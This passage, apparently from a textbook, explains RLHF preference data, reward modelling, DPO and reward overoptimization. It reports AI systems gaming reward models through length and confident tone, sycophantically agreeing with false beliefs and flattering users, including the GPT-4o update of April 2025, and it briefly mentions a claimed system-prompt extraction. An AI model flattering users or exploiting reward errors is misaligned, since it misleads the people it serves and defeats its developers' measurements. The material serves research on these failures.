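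Awkwardly, the person who writes the prompt in such an interface also judges the answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert mentions the open question of whether developers should separate the two roles to discourage flattery. Separating them makes long conversations impractical because the next turn has to wait for a choice.

### Scales, ties and thumbs

The rater's answer can take several forms.

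| Format | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Binary choice | A or B |
| 5-point scale | A much better, A better, tie, B better, B much better |
| 8-point scale | Four degrees of preference on each side, with no tie |
| Ranking | Several responses in order, sometimes with ties |
| Single rating | A score for one response, for example from 1 to 5 |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether one response was good or bad, usually from an ordinary user |

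A rating scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so raters have to favor one response. Anthropic's interface used an 8-point scale. For *Llama 2*, Meta similarly asked raters to pick a response and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, or say they were unsure. Developers often reduce these answers to a binary choice before training. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

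Recording the strength of a preference is still worthwhile, because a model can learn little from faint preferences. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the rater's choice on 80.7% of new pairs where one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible, which is barely better than chance. Lambert recalls that ChatGPT once asked him to choose between two answers with nearly the same content.

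Single ratings and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes are easy to collect during everyday use, but they don't compare one response with another. If a developer has ratings for several responses to the same prompt, it can pair the highest-rated one with a lower-rated one chosen at random, as has been done with UltraFeedback. A thumbs-down on a lone response can't be paired this way, so it needs a training method designed for unpaired labels, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

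Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that ratings and rankings of the same responses often lead to different preferences. People scored responses from a small model, Alpaca-7B, from 1 to 7. Separately, people compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers converted the scores into preferences by treating the higher-scored response as preferred and equal scores as a tie. Across 500 pairs, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rater, the figure was 42%.

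Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45% of the human pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while in only 14% the two formats picked opposite winners. When both produced a winner, it was the same response about two thirds of the time. Even so, the overall agreement of 40.6% is low, since raters who answered at random with the same overall frequencies would match about 33% of the time. Some of the mismatch is probably ordinary disagreement between people rather than an effect of the format. Within the ranking format, one person's answer matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

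The evaluation format also changed which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. They measured how often the chosen responses beat those of DaVinci-003. When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on rankings raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people scored responses one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for rankings and 5.0 for ratings. That difference is too small to show that ratings were better, but rankings no longer had a clear advantage. A developer that both trains and tests with side-by-side comparisons may therefore overestimate its progress.

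### How far raters agree

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group of raters, who judged the finished model and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers agreed with crowd workers on about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons.

A simple model gives a feel for these numbers. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

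$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to $q \approx 0.84$, or roughly one wrong label in six, and agreement of 63% corresponds to $q \approx 0.76$, or roughly one in four. With $q = 0.84$, the majority of three raters is right about 93% of the time. But using three raters triples the work, and OpenAI had only one person label most of its comparisons because of the cost.

Often, neither response in a pair is objectively better. One lawyer may want an aggressive mark-up of a contract, while another wants a short one that the seller will sign. A majority vote then hides a difference of opinion instead of removing an error. The InstructGPT paper makes a similar point about text that affects a minority group, suggesting that developers might want to give more weight to raters from that group.

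Some evidence suggests that raters in the same pool have similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the test provides little evidence of how well the reward models would predict the wider public's choices.

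### Better of two, but possibly wrong

Raters choose the best of the responses they are shown, but Lambert points out that all of those responses may be incorrect. In Meta's safety data for *Llama 2*, raters marked both responses as unsafe in 35% of comparisons. They marked both as safe in 47%, and only the preferred response as safe in the remaining 18%.

Such pairs can still be useful. If both mark-ups of the supply agreement miss the liability clause but one explains its changes clearly, the lawyer's choice teaches the reward model something about explanations, though not how to fix the clause, since neither response did. A developer that reused the preferred responses as demonstrations would train its model to miss the clause or, in Meta's case, to give unsafe answers. In some datasets, raters can reject both responses to deal with this problem.

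### Why the responses should come from the model itself

Suppose the policy has started adding a long, useless list of definitions to every contract. Lawyers would mark it down for this, but only if they saw it. If they instead compared mark-ups from another model that doesn't add such a list, their choices would give the reward model no information about the habit. Meta collected fresh comparisons before each new round of training to keep its reward model from going out of date in this way.

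The best evidence from human raters for collecting data in rounds is an experiment by Bai and colleagues. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project. They trained another on the same number, split equally between the early data, comparisons of responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of responses from the latest RLHF models. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second model. The later comparisons may also have been better for other reasons, since the researchers note that their pool of workers changed over time and probably improved.

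Later experiments vary the source of the responses more directly. *CroCo* (2026) reports that EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 test settings after DPO on its own responses. With pairs from another model, aya-3B, its gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. As aya-3B is the smaller model, one might suspect that its responses were simply worse. But *Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes a similar result with a much stronger source. A reward model trained on pairs of responses from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, led to a win rate of 26.8%, while one trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro led to 22.4%. Combining the two kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% without improving the score on a health benchmark, which suggests that the extra gain was mostly in style. (GPT-4.1 did the choosing in this experiment and also judged the results, so it is only indirect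 evidence about human comparisons.)

*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports an exception in which a version of Mistral-7B with little post-training learned more from pairs of responses written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far stronger model, than from its own. Models with more thorough post-training, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, still did better with their own. The kind of task may also matter. Experiments in *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) suggest that a model's own responses help mostly where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. So comparisons between another model's responses seem most useful early on, when a model can learn a lot from better responses, and less useful for correcting the particular faults of a model that is already good.

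### Repeating the cycle

Because RLHF needs fresh responses, developers collect comparisons in rounds. For *Llama 2*, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, because Meta added raters and they got faster. A rater wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness to make them more varied. During its five rounds of RLHF, Meta also included the previous version of the model when sampling responses for the next batch, so the same choices also showed whether the new version was better.

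Raters began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones. The share of pairs with only a negligible difference still rose sharply as the model improved, because raters were increasingly choosing between two good answers. Anthropic saw the same trend in its reward model, which predicted workers' choices with 74% accuracy on the earliest responses, 70% on the selected ones and 67% on those from the latest RLHF models. This is a basic difficulty with the method, since an ordinary rater's choice is likely to provide less information as the model improves. Harder prompts and more expert raters can delay the problem, but both slow down data collection.

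Most developers buy comparisons from a data vendor. In Lambert's account, the developer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions covering priorities and difficult cases. A smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might then run for six weeks with a delivery each week. The developer uses the early batches to find out where raters have misunderstood the instructions, and often throws much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

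Developers collect comparisons on a tight schedule. Vendors book raters weeks ahead, particularly experts in mathematics or programming, so a developer can't easily pause delivery if its model isn't ready. An inexperienced team may still be collecting comparisons in the last weeks from a model it already doubts. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model. The schedule is less tight for human-written demonstrations, because they don't depend on what the current model produces.

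### Open collections of human choices

Developers publish little of their human preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent human preference datasets released with models are from Nvidia's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as the previous release but about 3% of the number Meta collected for Llama 2.

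More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but not use language models. Between three and five people judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could also mark both responses as invalid, and the team removed any pair that anyone marked this way.

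For each remaining pair, the team kept the three judgements closest to one another and discarded the pair if these were more than two points apart. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But Wang and colleagues calculated this after removing the outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs, so it can't be compared with InstructGPT's 72.6%. The filter also has the drawback of removing questions on which well-informed people disagree.

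Ratings also differed between vendors. Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and code questions, and their ratings clustered around calling one response "better" than the other. Another company, Translated, managed the multilingual part, where ratings clustered around a tie. The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained raters to be more or less decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

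The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so all of the comparisons are off-policy for anyone training a newer model. A team without its own raters can use the dataset to train a general reward model, but the dataset won't include the mistakes that the team's own model makes.

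## How choices become a reward

To turn preference comparisons into a reward, developers assume that each response has a hidden score and that these scores determine how often raters choose one response over another. They then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

### From choices to scores

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a rater chooses A over B is A's share of their combined strength. If we write the strengths as $e^{r_A}$ and $e^{r_B}$, the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ can be any numbers, and

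$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. And since raters compare responses to the same prompt, their choices can't show whether a contract that scores 1.2 is better than a poem that scores 0.9. This isn't a problem in reinforcement learning, where the policy has to choose between responses to one prompt.

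To build a reward model, developers usually take the supervised fine-tuned model and add a layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. They train it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the parameters until the choices in the dataset are as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product of terms like the one above. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives a loss for each pair:

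$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model gives mark-up A of the supply agreement a score of 1.2 and mark-up B a score of 0.2. It therefore predicts a 73% chance that the lawyer chooses A. The derivative of the loss shows how strongly training then raises or lowers each score.

| The lawyer chose | Loss | Push on A's score | Push on B's score |
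|---|---|---|---|
| A | −log 0.73 = 0.31 | up, 0.27 | down, 0.27 |
| B | −log 0.27 = 1.31 | down, 0.73 | up, 0.73 |

The size of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so a surprising choice moves the scores more. If 100 lawyers judged this pair and 73 chose A, the pushes on A would cancel, leaving the scores unchanged. The gap therefore measures how often people prefer A, not how much better A is. A small improvement that every lawyer notices can produce a larger gap than a big improvement that half of them miss.

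Training changes these scores by adjusting the reward model's parameters, which are used to score every response. Raising the score of a mark-up that fixes the liability clause therefore tends to raise the scores of other mark-ups that fix it, so the model can score responses that nobody has compared.

Some developers modify the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap inside $\sigma$, with a larger margin for stronger preferences, so that the model had to score those responses further apart. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale. For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided the loss for each prompt by its number of pairs. Otherwise a prompt with nine ranked responses would have counted six times as much as a prompt with four.

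### What the model assumes about raters

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The model treats all raters as if they shared one scale. If 73% of lawyers always want an aggressive mark-up and 27% always want a short one, the scores are the same as if every lawyer chose the aggressive one 73% of the time. Lambert's textbook describes this as compressing many dimensions of preference into a single number.

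The model also assumes that choices are consistent. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair has a score gap of 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. But raters might prefer A to B for its liability clause, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone. If each of those preferences held 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores would all be equal, and the model would predict 50% for every pair despite the clear preferences in the data.

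Finally, the loss treats each choice as independent, so that errors in different directions cancel out over many comparisons. Lambert notes that raters' preferences can shift as they label more examples, and that how an interface displays the options affects their choices. If many raters share a habit, such as favouring a confident tone, the reward model learns the habit as though it were quality.

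### Reward with a price on drift

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to raise its average score while staying close to where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. In practice, developers multiply this difference by $\beta$ for each response they sample and subtract the result from its score. If the policy makes each token of a 300-token mark-up 5% more probable than the reference model does, the difference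 is 300 × log 1.05, or 14.6. With $\beta$ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.73.

The KL penalty exists because the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy drifts. Without a control like this, Lambert says, policies can repeat text, switch languages or fill their responses with special characters. The penalty also preserves some variety. Most RLHF systems still used it as of 2026.

The objective has an exact solution:

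$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If mark-ups A and B, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, are the only possible responses and are equally likely at first, the ideal policy at $\beta$ = 1 writes A 73% of the time, which matches the share of lawyers who prefer it. At $\beta$ = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at $\beta$ = 0.1 it is above 99.99%, so a low penalty almost eliminates B even though 27% of lawyers prefer it.

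Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Developers therefore approximate the solution by trial and error, most famously with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided the sum by solving the same equation for the reward:

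$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

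The policy now serves as its own reward model. A response's implied score is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since training began. At the start nothing has changed, so each response in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ = 0.1 and training raises the chosen mark-up's log-probability by 4 while lowering the rejected one's by 6. The gap between their scores is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. As in the reward model's loss, pairs that the policy already orders correctly get smaller updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

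DPO is much simpler than reinforcement learning and needs much less computation, partly because it generates no responses during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

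DPO gives up the ability to score new responses. If the policy develops a flaw partway through training, the fixed pairs may contain nothing that penalizes it. The loss also depends only on the gap between the changes in the two log-probabilities, so in the example above it would still be 0.31 if the chosen mark-up's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 12. Lambert says that both probabilities often do fall in practice, and that some of that probability may go to responses outside the dataset, though the practical effect is not well understood. One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response. Another is online DPO, which generates and labels new pairs during training but is less simple.

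Several controlled comparisons since then have found that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training it with DPO raised the average to 60.3. Their best PPO run scored higher, but most PPO runs with a decent reward model only matched DPO, even though the researchers reported each run's best checkpoint. The difference is small, so it makes sense that many developers still use DPO. Lambert thinks the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

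### When a higher score means a worse response

A reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning is good at exploiting its errors. In overoptimization, the policy's measured reward keeps rising while the true quality of its responses levels off or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can earn high scores on new prompts too, for instance by writing long, confident responses, but those scores no longer reliably indicate quality.

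Measuring this with human raters would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each small model and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

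The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\,d) \quad\text{or}\quad R(d) = d\,(a - c\log d)$$

where $a$ and $c$ depend on the reward model. The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the reward model simply picks the best of $n$ responses, and the second is for reinforcement learning. On the first curve, quality peaks at $d = a/2c$ and is back at its starting level by $d = a/c$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

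Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more.

The KL penalty kept the policy from drifting as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so stopping training early would have had the same effect. Lambert, by contrast, writes in his textbook that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on their training settings, so the question seems open.

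Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the measured score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any measured gain is real and half is luck, so quality still rises as the score does. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be worse or more systematic than that, most plausibly because the policy has started producing kinds of responses that the reward model never learned to judge.

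Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a set of human preference comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. The test can reveal quirks of one reward model, but not biases that both halves of the data share.

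Overoptimization also occurs with DPO, which doesn't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem.

### Choosing a reward model

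If better reward models allow more optimization, developers need a way to tell which ones are better. One way is to test how often a model picks the right response from a set. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard test of this kind, went with worse results after RLHF.

RewardBench 2, from 2025, is a harder version in which the reward model usually has to find the one good response among four. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The best model in the initial results averaged 84.1%, but got only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Another part covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score red and green well above any wrong answer and close to each other,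 since training would push the policy towards the higher-scoring answer even if the preference were arbitrary, making its responses less varied.

Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from several other benchmarks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores. The relationship mostly disappeared when reward models were used for PPO training. Low-scoring reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to similar results.

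The model from which the reward model was trained mattered more. The policy was a Tülu model, and reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve it despite high benchmark scores, although both families descend from the same Llama base model. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also did worse. The researchers advise developers to train their own reward model using the method behind a top-scoring one, rather than download that model. They also cite 2025 work by Razin and colleagues, which found that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy. This fits the update rule for reinforcement learning. If a reward model ranks four mark-ups correctly but gives them nearly identical scores, each score is close to the average and the policy barely changes.

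### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

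where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve beats the average by roughly $s\sqrt{2\log n}$. Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, further drift from the starting policy adds risk without raising this limit.

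The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. With $p$ = 1 and no limit on drift, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range by training small reward models on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for people. The best quality they reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for their smallest model, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slowdown. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

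These experiments selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, and did not train a policy. The simulated noise also followed the Bradley-Terry model, with independent errors that cancel out as the data grows. Human raters can share mistakes, and with more comparisons the reward model would only learn those mistakes more reliably.

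## Where human choices mislead training

Some mistakes that raters share come from what people like to hear. If raters tend to choose answers that flatter them, the policy learns to flatter.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with users, or praising them, when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

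To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels predicted the raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

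Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and compared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable response above the bare correction 95% of the time, partly because full answers have an advantage over curt ones. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the agreeable responses, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

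Crowd workers also chose explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their errors probably came more from ignorance than from vanity. The agreeable responses were also unusually convincing, because the researchers used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

Agreeing with the user is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. They applied the grader to three sets of human choices. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people chose the response that agreed more, minus how often they chose the one that agreed less.

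| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. But visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of raters and checking a dataset's balance before training on it. Even correct choices could mislead a reward model if most users in the data are right, because the model may learn to reward agreement itself.

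### How a weak preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with probability $p$ before reinforcement learning. Under the ideal RLHF policy, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

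$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that agree and $m_0$ is the average over those that correct the user.

If raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.5 higher. With $\beta$ = 0.25, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e^2$, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would then do so 65% of the time. Starting from 1%, the rate would rise only to 7%, so the raters' bias has less effect on a model that already rarely agrees with the false belief.

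Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. So stronger optimization doesn't always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell, and that the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

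One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, which is 0.5 in the example, stops agreement from rising while changing the RLHF policy as little as possible. But the developer must be able to detect such agreement reliably during training, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

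They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes a prompt and judges the responses, because that person is likely to share any misconception in the prompt. Using different people for the two tasks might help, but it would not have solved the problem in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, where independent crowd workers still chose some of the persuasive falsehoods.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

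The best-documented failure in a widely used product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The rollout finished the next day, a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

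OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. One update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of these changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

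The company did not publish the weight it gave each signal, but made-up numbers can illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on users' votes, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If votes count for a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.54. If they count for more than a third, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

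OpenAI says the votes are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the users who vote are the ones being flattered, and they vote before any bad advice has had consequences. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The reward may not have been the only cause of the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, which included an instruction to try to match "the user's vibe".

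OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one could miss sycophancy in much the same way as the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

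After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI also changed the training for GPT-5, scoring responses for sycophancy in realistic conversations and using the score as a reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This suggests that developers can greatly reduce a bias in human feedback once they define and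 measure it separately, though OpenAI changed much else between the two models.

A later experiment helps explain why user ratings do little to prevent flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A developer that collected only the quality ratings would conclude that the sycophantic model was better.

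### Length, lists and confidence

Raters also respond to features that have little to do with whether an answer is right. Lambert lists preferences for long responses and for certain formatting, as well as prefix bias, in which the opening of a response influences the choice too much. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. It also cites an experiment with a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes, in which the policy learned to write longer, lower-quality responses.

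People have understandable reasons for these preferences. A longer answer often contains more of what the reader needs, and a numbered list is easy to check against a list of questions. But the model can learn to add length without adding content. A lawyer who has five minutes to compare two mark-ups of a supply agreement may reasonably assume that the one with twenty comments was done more carefully than the one with eight. After enough training on such choices, the model may write twenty comments on every contract, even when fewer are needed.

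Length is easy to count, so developers can correct for it. One method adds a separate term for length to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a response's length and $\gamma$ measures how much raters favour length. The developer estimates $\gamma$ together with the scores, then leaves the length term out when using the scores as a reward. The operators of Chatbot Arena have similarly adjusted their model rankings for length and formatting since 2024. Developers can also subtract a length penalty from the reward, or collect pairs in which the shorter response is better.

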